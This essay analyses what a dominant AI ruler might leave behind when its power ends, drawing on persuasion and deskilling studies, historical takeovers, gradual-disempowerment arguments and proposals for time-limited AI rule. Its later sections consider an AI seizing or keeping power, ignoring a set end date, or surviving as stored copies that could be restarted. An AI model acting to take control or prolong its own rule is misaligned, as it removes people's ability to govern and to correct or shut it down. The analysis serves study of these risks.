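The treaty's survival would depend heavily on how much of the work the Administrator had left to people. Human judges and inspectors would have careers to protect, like the Rhinelanders who defended the French codes. If the Administrator had decided every case and searched every ship itself, few people would have a stake in the treaty, and the states would have to build courts and an inspectorate from nothing.

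## Do people keep what an AI taught them once it is gone?

Nobody has lived under a dominant AI system and then lost it, so researchers cannot study its legacy as they study the Habsburgs'. They can, however, run small experiments in which they give people an AI's help, take it away and measure what remains. In one experiment, people passed a machine's discovery on to others who had never seen the machine, but in another, the lesson faded after it had passed through about two people. Other studies suggest that people can end up worse at a task than they were before they used the AI.

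### Copying a machine's solution

In a transmission chain experiment, one person attempts a task, the next watches that attempt before trying it, and so on. Each place in the chain counts as a generation. If researchers put a machine in one place, they can count how many later generations behave differently because of it.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) used this method with 177 people, who played in 1,600 chains of eight. Each player saw a map of six points joined by one-way links and had 15 seconds to enter a route of eight moves, each of which won or lost points. People tend to give up on a route that starts with a large loss, even if it leads to bigger gains later. In half the chains, an algorithm took the second of the eight positions. The researchers gave it the opposite tendency but adjusted it to score about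 as well as a person overall.

On maps where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players with no algorithm ahead of them (the best single move on a map was worth 140 points). The next person scored about 13 points more than those players, which could have been chance, and people further down the chain gained nothing.

Players did not know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm, so prejudice against machines cannot explain why they lost the algorithm's idea. They copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm than from people whose routes scored equally well. They also copied less from people whose routes included large losses. Each player apparently changed the route a little towards what seemed sensible, and a few such changes removed the algorithm's idea.

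In a simulation by the same team, the improvement lasted if algorithms kept reappearing along the chain. But an AI that keeps reappearing is still exerting influence, so this result doesn't show that people keep what it taught them once it is gone.

### A discovery that outlasted the machines

A later experiment had a different result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines filled three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that.

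The new maps had a hidden structure. A player who accepted three losses of 50 points reached an area where every move could earn 400. The best possible score over ten moves was therefore 7 × 400 − 3 × 50, or 2,650, while a player who always took the largest immediate reward could score at most 2,000. Nobody played the same map twice, so players had to learn the principle, not just a route.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, someone in the next generation learned it. In nine of those, people used it in every generation through the last, four generations after the machines had gone. In each generation, 30 to 50 per cent of people in the populations with machines could explain in writing that accepting early losses was worthwhile, so they were not just copying the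 strategy.

The lesson weakened over time: people in the mixed populations scored about 405 points more than those in the all-human ones in the first generation after the machines, but only 229 more in the last. The strategy also died out in six of the 15 populations over three handovers. If the chance of losing it were the same at each handover, that chance would be about 16 per cent, and at that rate only about one population in nine would still have the strategy after ten more generations. Larger populations might keep it longer, since Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger groups were less likely to lose complex skills.

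The two experiments differed in several ways, so it is hard to say why only one lesson lasted. In 2022, each player watched one attempt by whoever came before. In 2025, players saw the average scores of five people or machines, chose one to learn from, and watched four demonstrations. About 90 per cent of those who could choose a machine did, because the machines scored far better. Simulations suggest that this choice mattered, because the machines' discovery survived when simulated learners copied the best performer, but the machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random.

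Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last if people would rarely make it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works. In their pilot experiments, people found easy strategies without help and could not pass on long, exact sequences of moves. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, but it does not meet the condition that people can learn the discovery. Biologists have not learned to do what AlphaFold does, so they would lose the ability to make such accurate predictions if they lost the program.

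Based on these conditions, port inspectors might keep using a search technique the Administrator invented, because they could see that it found more contraband. They would have more trouble seeing that the weapons ban worked, since its main benefit would be preventing a war.

### How long a changed opinion lasts

Opinions are not scored, so people have less reason to keep a new one. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with the model GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular points, while others discussed an unrelated subject. Discussing the theory with the model reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

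In 2026 the journal *Science* issued a warning about the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released that September, covering 2,044 people in the main analyses, still show a fall of about 20 per cent. Only the first of their two experiments, with 748 people, included follow-ups, at ten days and two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the study's results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

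Political opinions seem to drift back faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect on their opinions remained. If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 6 per cent of it would be left after three months and almost none after a year. But one follow-up cannot show whether the remaining effect would keep fading or last.

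People may also keep false things an AI taught them. GPT-4o was more persuasive when researchers told it to fill its arguments with facts, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian reprint of a Bloomberg column, describes this result.

More recent work has tried to prepare people for claims they have not yet heard. AI-written articles that warned American voters about false election rumours still had a measurable effect a week later, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* covers two experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. The results suggest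 that one conversation with a chatbot could make people less receptive to conspiracy theories about later events. If that holds up, those people learned something about judging evidence that they could apply to subjects the AI had never discussed.

### Words that spread from chatbots

People also pick up habits that no one set out to teach them. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", unusually often. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura and colleagues, 2024) covers about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube. Speakers used such words up to 51 per cent more often in the 18 months after ChatGPT's release than in the three years before. Some speakers may have read from scripts that AI helped write, but the researchers later found increases in podcast conversations too.

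These studies show that ChatGPT's vocabulary spread, but they can't show whether it would last without the chatbot, because ChatGPT is still in use. The vocabulary may fade even while people keep using ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024. Embarrassment may have been enough to make writers use it less.

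### Beliefs that circulate between people and models

Developers also train new chatbots on what people write and prefer, and people then take the chatbots' answers as evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a whole population certain of something false. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and very hard to change, a narrower meaning than in *AGI and Lock-in*.

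Their model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity, such as the share of ships that carry banned weapons. People keep making imperfect observations of their own, which would eventually lead each of them to the right answer. The AI combines everybody's beliefs and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own views twice.

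Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Each time a belief goes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is above 1, the recycled belief gains weight exponentially, while the evidence from new observations grows at a steady rate. The group then becomes more and more certain of its early errors and has zero chance of ever settling on the truth. If the number is below 1, the new observations outweigh the recycled belief and the group reaches the truth.

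With 100 people and one AI, weights slightly above 0.1 cross the threshold. At 0.11 each, the number is 1.21. After 100 rounds, or 50 trips round the loop, the recycled belief has nearly 14,000 times its original weight, while the evidence from observations has grown only a hundredfold.

The result depends on people never noticing that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people check facts and that AI systems can have sources of knowledge other than their users. They also note that people may trust each member of a large group less, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

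Each person in the model keeps a separate record of their own observations. If the AI disappears and λ₂ drops to zero, everyone immediately returns to that record and the false belief vanishes. Real people rarely keep what they have seen so separate from what they have heard, so the false belief could outlast the AI. It could also survive if people talked to one another, which they don't do in this version of the model. If each of the 100 people gave every other person a weight of just over 0.01, they could keep the belief going among themselves without the AI.

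Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who could see all their opinions. On each of the four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. Since the same model played every person, this may tell us more about that model than about people.

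The researchers' evidence from real conversations is mixed. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, using a year of records from a website where 167,062 people had about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. Since the site never took the chatbot away, they could not test whether variety would recover.

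### Skills that weaken when AI does the work

Using an AI can also leave people less skilled than they were before. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without the AI.

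The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention, but the study cannot prove it. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier instead. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. This suggests that something else had changed too, perhaps the mix of patients.

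A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam that everyone took without AI. Those whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did 127 per cent better than students without one on practice problems, and about as well as them in the exam.

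The hints prevented the harm but did not improve the students' exam results. In the experiment with the hidden strategy, by contrast, people had to practise the machine's method and then demonstrate it to others. What people keep after an AI is gone seems to depend partly on whether they had to do the work while it was there.

### From months to decades

These studies followed people for at most two months after an AI's influence ended, and the Administrator's fifty years would be 300 times as long. The "generations" in the machine-discovery experiment fall even further short of real ones, because the typical participant finished in about 14 minutes.

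The persuasion experiments may greatly underestimate what a dominant AI would leave behind. Most participants had one conversation and then went back to friends, newspapers and habits the AI had not influenced. After fifty years of AI rule, few people would have earlier habits to go back to. A ruling AI could also teach children, repeat its message every day and reward people who agreed.

People might keep less of what a dominant AI taught them than these studies suggest. Participants had volunteered and were usually paid, so they had little reason to resent the AI. People who had lived under a ruler they hated might reject even its useful ideas because of where they came from, though no experiment has tested this.

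We therefore cannot use figures like the 36 to 42 per cent of persuasion that lasted a month to estimate how much of an AI ruler's teaching would last a century. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful. People who could see which strategy worked had a reason to keep it whoever ruled them, and that reason would still apply after fifty years. The evidence on skill is harder to extend to longer periods. No one retested the doctors or the students to see whether their ability came back. All the doctors had also learned the job before the AI arrived, whereas decades of automation could produce a generation that had never learned it.

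### Institutions that nobody can run

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Governments and economies now serve people fairly well, partly because voters and customers can make demands and partly because even dictators need people's work and taxes. For over a century, about 60 per cent of national income in the United States has gone to pay for labour.

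If AI did most of the work, a state that lived off taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals, which could spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on AI. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would give employers another reason to use machines. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system plotted against anyone.

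*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how government agencies might lose the analysts who could plan ahead, until rebuilding that expertise cost more than anyone would pay. The paper is mainly concerned with AI systems that stay, but the same process would affect what was left if the systems went. In the paper's simulation, institutions reach this point after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from any real agency, so they are better read as an illustration than a forecast.

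Ryan Greenblatt, who debated lasting AI rule with Matthew Barnett, doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers can cheaply make AI systems that do what their users want, because people could then ask their own systems to warn them and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that loyal systems would not be enough, because competition would still favour whoever handed over the most decisions to AI. The disagreement is partly about whether people who saw the danger could agree to limit that competition. Even if they could, AI systems that protected people's interests would not necessarily keep them able to manage without AI.

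A rich society could pay people to keep skills it no longer needed every day. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars from its courses, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The navy still had books, instruments and officers who knew the method. A skill would be much harder to recover if no living person had ever practised it, as may have been the case for some crafts in Britain after Roman rule.

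The Administrator would leave working rules if human inspectors and judges had applied them. But if it had searched every ship itself and the states had stopped hiring inspectors at the start, the last inspector would have retired ten years before the shutdown, assuming a forty-year career. The states would still have the treaty's text and might still believe in the ban, but nobody would know how to search a ship.

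The Jesuits avoided losing their knowledge during their 41-year suppression because members in Russia kept training novices. States without people still training inspectors would have to relearn inspection while rivals might already be rebuilding their weapons. They might decide it was safer to switch the Administrator back on, which would restore its control.

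## How far do past takeovers resemble one by AI?

No experiment lasts long enough to show what a ruling AI would leave behind after decades in power, so writers on AI have looked for historical precedents. Most of these writers ask how a small or subordinate group took over, and say less about what remained after it lost power. What remains depends heavily on carriers, meaning the people, texts, organisations or machines through which a rule or norm passes to later generations. Unlike past powers, an AI-run order might not rely mostly on people as its carriers.

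### Egypt's slave-soldiers

The Mamluks were slave-soldiers who seized Egypt in 1250. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay that Humzah Khan co-wrote, treats them as a medieval failure of AI alignment. Muslim rulers had bought slave-soldiers since the ninth century because they did not trust tribal allies. Boys, preferably Turks, trained for 10 to 15 years, converted to Islam and gained their freedom. Two rules limited their power. A Mamluk's freeborn sons could not become Mamluks, and his land went back to the state when he died.

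Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. He died in November 1249, during a French invasion. His regiment helped defeat the invaders and capture their king, Louis IX. When al-Salih's son Turanshah threatened to purge its senior officers, the regiment killed him and took over the state, ruling at first through al-Salih's widow and a child from the old dynasty.

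The essay calls the Mamluks "initially perfectly aligned", but historians describe their loyalty more narrowly. According to David Ayalon, a pioneer of Mamluk studies, a Mamluk was loyal to the master who had bought and freed him, and to the comrades who had served that master with him. The regiment owed no such loyalty to Turanshah, who had been living far away in what is now Turkey. On this reading, the training worked, but it produced loyalty to one man, who had since died. An AI system built to obey a particular person could cause the same trouble when that person died or left office.

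The essay also claims that rapid turnover stopped any family from founding a dynasty. The 47 sultans reigned for only 5.7 years on average, which implies about a one in six chance of losing the throne in any given year. But the sultan Qalawun and his descendants held it with a few interruptions from 1279 to 1382, though officers controlled many of these rulers. The regime lasted 267 years, somewhat longer than the average empire on Arbesman's list. As evidence that Egypt benefited from the regime, the essay quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who held a judgeship from one of the Mamluk sultans and praised the Mamluks for rescuing Islam.

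The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517 and hanged the last Mamluk sultan, but they kept many of his men. They made Khayr Bey, a Mamluk who had changed sides, governor, and other Mamluks went on commanding troops and collecting taxes. An Ottoman code of 1525 retained many tax rules from the time of Sultan Qaytbay, who had died in 1496. However, the Ottomans replaced Egypt's four chief judges, one for each school of Sunni law, with a single Ottoman judge. By the eighteenth century Mamluk households dominated the country again, until Governor Muhammad Ali invited their leaders to a ceremony in Cairo's citadel in 1811 and had his soldiers kill them.

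Jane Hathaway, a historian of Ottoman Egypt, disputes the view that the Mamluks outlived their sultanate by almost three centuries. In *The Politics of Households in Ottoman Egypt* (1997), she argues that the leading household of the eighteenth century grew out of the Ottoman garrison, and that such households included many freeborn men. If she is right, a way of recruiting soldiers survived the sultanate, but the Mamluk organisation did not.

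The Mamluks are the closest of these precedents to AI because of how they recruited. They replaced themselves by buying and training strangers, much as an AI-run order could replace its systems by training new ones, and after 1250 they controlled the training. However, they needed foreign dealers to supply every recruit and living teachers to train him, whereas an AI system that could copy itself would need neither.

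### A company that became a government

The East India Company, an English trading firm, began with a security force and became an army with a trading division, according to History News Network's *William Dalrymple's Case Study*. In 1757 the Company won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. The historian William Dalrymple calls this a "palace coup" because Bengali bankers had paid the Company more than £4 million to remove an unpopular ruler, according to a Lowy Institute review of his book. The Company soon governed the bankers in his place.

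Comparisons with technology companies sometimes exaggerate the Company's size. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, says the Company controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century. The Lowy Institute review says it controlled half of Britain's trade, which is far more plausible.

Dalrymple compared the East India Company with technology companies in the New York Times in August 2026, Common Dreams reports. About 40 per cent of British members of Parliament held shares in the Company, and its army grew to more than 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. Technology companies have no armies, although the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI reserve officers in June 2025. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations". After a large rebellion in India in 1857, the British government took over the Company's territories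 and army.

The East India Company's fall in 1858 is less reassuring about AI than it sounds, because the Company dominated much of India but never Britain, where Parliament had been tightening its control over the firm for decades. Parliament bailed the Company out and began to regulate it in 1773, set up a board to supervise it in 1784, and ended its trading business in 1833. By 1858 the Company was in effect a branch of the British government, though it still had shareholders. An AI system that dominated every country would have no government above it with the power to remove it.

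The handover from the East India Company to the Crown in 1858 was unusually complete. Queen Victoria's proclamation confirmed the Company's officials in their posts and accepted its treaties with Indian princes. Its last governor-general, Charles Canning, became the Crown's first viceroy. But many of its European soldiers objected to changing employers without a new enlistment bounty, and about 10,000 took their discharge. Shareholders continued to draw a dividend of 10.5 per cent from Indian revenues until Parliament bought them out and dissolved the Company in 1874.

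The Company also left behind the universities of Calcutta, Bombay and Madras, founded in 1857, its last full year in power. All three still operate. The historian Joshua Ehrlich sees a parallel with technology companies, which have also moved into science and education, areas that states long regarded as their own responsibility (Ehrlich and Venkat, *CASI Deep Dive*).

The East India Company's best-known law took effect only after the Company had lost power. A commission under Thomas Macaulay drafted a penal code for India in the 1830s, and officials argued over it for two decades before the colonial legislature passed it in 1860. India and Pakistan kept the code at independence in 1947. Pakistan still uses it. India replaced it only in July 2024, with a code that repeats many of its offences under new numbers.

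The Indian Penal Code survived the end of British rule because most of the judges, lawyers and police who worked with it stayed in their jobs and still needed a criminal law. Its survival is weaker evidence of the East India Company's own influence. The Crown would surely have given India some criminal code anyway, so the Company's contribution was to have a particular text ready.

### Conquerors and messengers

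In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) examines how small Spanish and Portuguese forces overpowered much larger societies within a few years. He warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

Hernán Cortés relied on local allies to conquer the Aztec capital in 1521. By Kokotajlo's figures, they supplied 80,000 to 200,000 warriors, at least 98 per cent of his army, alongside about 1,000 Spaniards. Smallpox had also killed many people on all sides. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies, but they still needed local people to grow food and collect tribute. Tlaxcala, the most important ally, kept its own council and some privileges throughout the colonial period. An AI system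 that could replace its human allies with machines would have less reason to leave them anything.

Spain's influence on Mexico kept growing after Spain lost control of it. By common estimates, most Mexicans still spoke an Indigenous language at independence in 1821. A century later only a small minority did, because governments run by Spanish speakers made Spanish the language of schools, courts and the army. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa for Portugal in 1510 and India annexed it in 1961, but Goa's family law still comes from the Portuguese civil code of 1867.

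People who write about AI takeover have also mentioned the Manchus, whom a Chinese general let through the Great Wall in 1644 to help him fight rebels. The Manchus stayed and ruled China until 1912. They made Chinese men shave their foreheads and wear a long braid, on pain of death. Most men in the cities cut off their braids within a few years of the dynasty's fall, but the new republic claimed almost all of the dynasty's territory. Men had worn the braid to avoid punishment, just as people paid the port levy described earlier only to avoid a fine, whereas the republic wanted the territory for itself.

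A takeover can happen without conquest or even a change of ruler. The precedents in *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) are Chinese officials who gained power by handling the emperor's papers. In the eighth century, after a major rebellion, the Tang emperors began using palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Niu expects AI systems that sort, summarise and draft documents for officials to gain power in the same way, while people keep the formal right to decide.

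A warlord massacred the Tang dynasty's eunuchs in 903, and the dynasty fell four years later. Later rulers kept the eunuchs' office but gave it to ordinary officials, and under the Song dynasty it ran military affairs. People who removed an AI system might likewise keep sending every important document through one office.

### When the legacy is a loss

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries mainly about human elites who rule through AI. He thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome is what colonial rule did to Indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children and attacked religious practices, and many communities could no longer sustain work and rituals that their ancestors had practised for thousands of years.

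Carvalho describes how AI could cause a similar collapse without a ban. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks people may stop learning skills that machines have mastered. A program that outperforms 85 per cent of human coders might then outperform 95 per cent of the next generation without having improved. That generation would also have fewer skilled adults to learn from. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

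The comparison is weakest on why practices disappear. Colonial governments deliberately attacked the practices that were lost, whereas people under AI might only neglect theirs and keep written records of them. Such records can help a great deal in reviving a practice. The Wampanoag language of Massachusetts had gone without fluent speakers for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began to revive it in the 1990s, using old letters, land deeds and a Bible printed in 1663. Children now learn the language, though the revival took decades of work.

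Carvalho also mentions the fall in literacy after the western Roman Empire collapsed, and Britain is an extreme example of that kind of loss. A rebel general took much of Britain's army to Gaul in 407, and Roman administration ended in about 410. New coins had almost stopped arriving several years earlier. Within a few decades, people had mostly stopped using coins as money, making pottery on a wheel and building with brick and mortar. The towns emptied, and English eventually replaced Latin and the Celtic languages in the east.

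Rome lost both Gaul and Britain, but more of its institutions survived in Gaul. The Frankish kings there relied on Roman landowners and bishops who could still write letters, run estates and judge disputes, and the Latin spoken there became French. In Britain, army pay had supported much of the economy, and no new ruler took over the soldiers and officials. Archaeologists disagree about how suddenly the economy collapsed. At least one household, at Chedworth in Gloucestershire, still had the money and craftsmen to lay a new mosaic floor after 424. Roman roads also stayed in use for centuries because they needed hardly any staff.

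An AI-run order could end more like Roman Britain than like the East India Company. Victoria confirmed thousands of the Company's officials in their posts. Carvalho notes that even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a butler and a blacksmith, and that the owner of capable machines might need none of them. His point is about power, but it also applies to legacies, because stewards and clerks could have shown a new ruler how things worked. Roman Britain lost people like these, and an AI-run order might never have them at all.

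### Copies that someone could restart

An AI-run order could leave working copies of itself, which no past power could do. A Mamluk training manual from 1366 survives in a Dublin library, but the manual isn't enough to recreate a Mamluk regiment.

Suppose the Administrator employed 1,000 human inspectors, spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and nobody trained any more after the shutdown. Half would have retired after 20 years and all of them after 40. Now suppose that people also stored 20 copies of the Administrator, each with a 5 per cent chance of being lost in any given year. The chance that a particular copy lasts 50 years is

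0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%

and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

1 − (1 − 0.077)²⁰ ≈ 80%

One surviving copy would be enough, whereas one elderly inspector would need years to train a class.

This calculation overstates the chance that a copy survives, because it assumes that each is lost independently. A government that feared the Administrator's return would try to destroy them all at once. They could also become unreadable together. In 1986 the BBC recorded a survey of British life on laser discs to mark the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England. By 2002 so few machines could play the discs that researchers had to write software imitating the original computer, though the parchment book was still legible. Capable AI systems might make this kind of recovery easier, but somebody would still need the hardware and a reason to try.

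A restarted copy of the Administrator would have its knowledge and aims, but not its drones or factories. States might use the copy only as an adviser, perhaps to explain the old inspection methods, in which case it would be part of the Administrator's institutional legacy. If it regained the power to enforce its decisions, its control would only have been interrupted. The Ottomans hanged the last Mamluk sultan, so he could not return, but people who switched off a dominant AI could not be as sure that its rule was over while a copy might still exist.

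### Values and institutions that support each other

Even a perfect copy of the old order would not restore the way people had behaved under it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a workshop paper, uses persistence studies to argue that values and institutions keep each other in place. In surveys, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. People have reason to use connections where officials are unfair, and doing so helps keep officials unfair.

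Expectations can have the same effect. If everyone believes the system is rigged, a firm that depends on strangers trusting one another will probably fail, and its failure will seem to confirm the belief. The economists Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz call such beliefs "equilibrium fictions". Kazeev and Phan use this idea to explain why reforms from above often fail, since a government can change the rules without changing what people expect.

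They are writing about how to train AI, not about what an AI would leave behind after losing power. They argue that an AI that followed local preferences would help people use their connections and would strengthen a corrupt system. They want developers to aim for competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for law, and to adapt to local values only within those limits.

Their historical evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon's (2011) finding that Africans whose ancestors suffered most from the slave trades trust other people less, and a 2016 study linking civic life in Italian cities to self-government in the Middle Ages. They say such evidence rules out the view that values merely reflect today's institutions. But they do not cite Conley and Kelly, whose re-tests cast doubt on many such findings. The idea that rules and expectations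 support each other is still plausible, and it would help explain the Habsburg results if those hold up.

If Kazeev and Phan are right about this, a dominant AI could leave less behind than an empire did. When the Habsburgs fell, their ministers lost power, but clerks, teachers and parents remained. Clerks could still treat people honestly, and parents could still tell children to expect it. A dominant AI might both run the courts and teach children what to expect from them, so switching it off would end both at once.

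The argument also raises a problem for their own proposal. Rule by a dominant AI, even one that was accurate, honest and lawful, would still be a reform from above. After fifty years of dealing with it, people would know that the AI did not take bribes, but they would have learned little about whether a human clerk would. The AI would have had to let people practise governing one another honestly for honest government to outlast it.

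### Which findings carry over

The table sorts the main historical findings by whether they depend on people who worked for the old power or learned from it.

| Finding about past powers | Does it depend on such people? | What it implies for an AI-run order |
|---|---|---|
| Successors keep the parts they can use | No | Ports, maps, software and records could all find new owners |
| Shared standards last because nobody gains by leaving alone | No | File formats could last as long as somebody can maintain them |
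| Rules last when people profit from them | Only partly: landowners can defend a law without having worked for its maker | An AI that gave people property or rights would leave defenders |
| Officials carry their methods into the next government | Yes | An AI that employed few officials would leave few to carry them |
| People learn to trust an office by dealing with its staff | Yes | Trust in a machine may not extend to the people who replace it |
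| Skills disappear when nobody trains beginners | Yes, for human skills | People could lose them, but a stored copy would not |

The findings that don't depend on human staff are the most likely to apply to AI, because they are mostly about things that successors wanted anyway. It is much less certain that findings about habits and administrative skill apply, and these include most of what persistence studies try to measure. Past powers usually left part of their order in place, such as a tax code with new judges or a regiment under a new flag, because their former staff kept what they could and adapted it. An AI-run order with few human staff might leave little that people could continue by themselves, but also a stored AI system that could run nearly all of it again.

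## Could an AI's power be made temporary by design?

People who built a dominant AI system could try to decide in advance how its power would end. Several writers have proposed this because they think the world may need a strong authority while it learns to handle dangerous technology, but they do not want that authority to last. But an AI system strong enough to keep order until an agreed date might also be strong enough to ignore the date.

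### A nanny with a fixed term

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) imagines a machine that would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The machine would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would watch the whole world and command a huge force of robots. It would help to end disease and scarcity, and stop anyone from building technology that threatened its work. Goertzel, an AI researcher, hoped that by the time of the handover people would know how to get safely through the "Singularity", the upheaval that he and other futurists expect from machines far more intelligent than humans.

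Some of the nanny's goals would limit its power. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from rapidly changing its own intelligence, and from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who said it had misread its instructions.

These goals could conflict when the term ran out. A more intelligent AI is the kind of technology that could threaten the nanny's work, yet the nanny would have to let someone build one. If most people had grown fond of the nanny, its inhibition against unpopular acts would also give it a reason to stay in power.

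Goertzel admits that 200 years is an arbitrary figure. If people had not solved the hard problems by then, he suggests, they could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries. Suppose the chance of renewal at the end of each term is *q*. The nanny's expected time in power is then

200/(1 − *q*) years

If the nanny had a 50 per cent chance of renewal at the end of each term, it would rule for 400 years on average. A 90 per cent chance would raise the average to 2,000 years, about as long as the longest-lived empires on Ciliberti's list. The nanny would then have a 59 per cent chance of still ruling after its first thousand years.

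Critics asked Goertzel why the nanny would not make itself a dictator. He replied that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. He also thinks that arguments that AI systems will seek power apply mainly to systems with rivals of similar strength, which the nanny would not have. He answered "Oops" when asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch.

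Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a different objection, summarised in GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*. They argued that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems involved in making a far more powerful AI safe. If so, a nanny AI would give people little extra time, because they would have to solve most of those problems before building it.

Goertzel's later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for both a nanny that delays the Singularity and one that prevents it forever. People living under either one might not be able to tell which they had until the 200 years were up.

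### Asking what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), another AI researcher, proposed a very powerful AI whose power would end when it found something better. The AI would work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. The AI would act only where people's imagined wishes largely agreed.

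He meant this as an "initial dynamic", a first process whose main job is to determine what should replace it. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all, in which case the system would shut itself down. It would also stop visibly and safely if humanity's wishes proved too confused to work out.

This avoids an arbitrary date, but the programmers would still have to define the first process. Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions might lead to different final arrangements, each best by its own standard. He chose to start from humanity's combined wishes because a collective process could later let each person go their own way. If the programmers started from separate individual wishes, nobody could rewrite the rules for how those wishes interact, so any mistake in the rules would be permanent.

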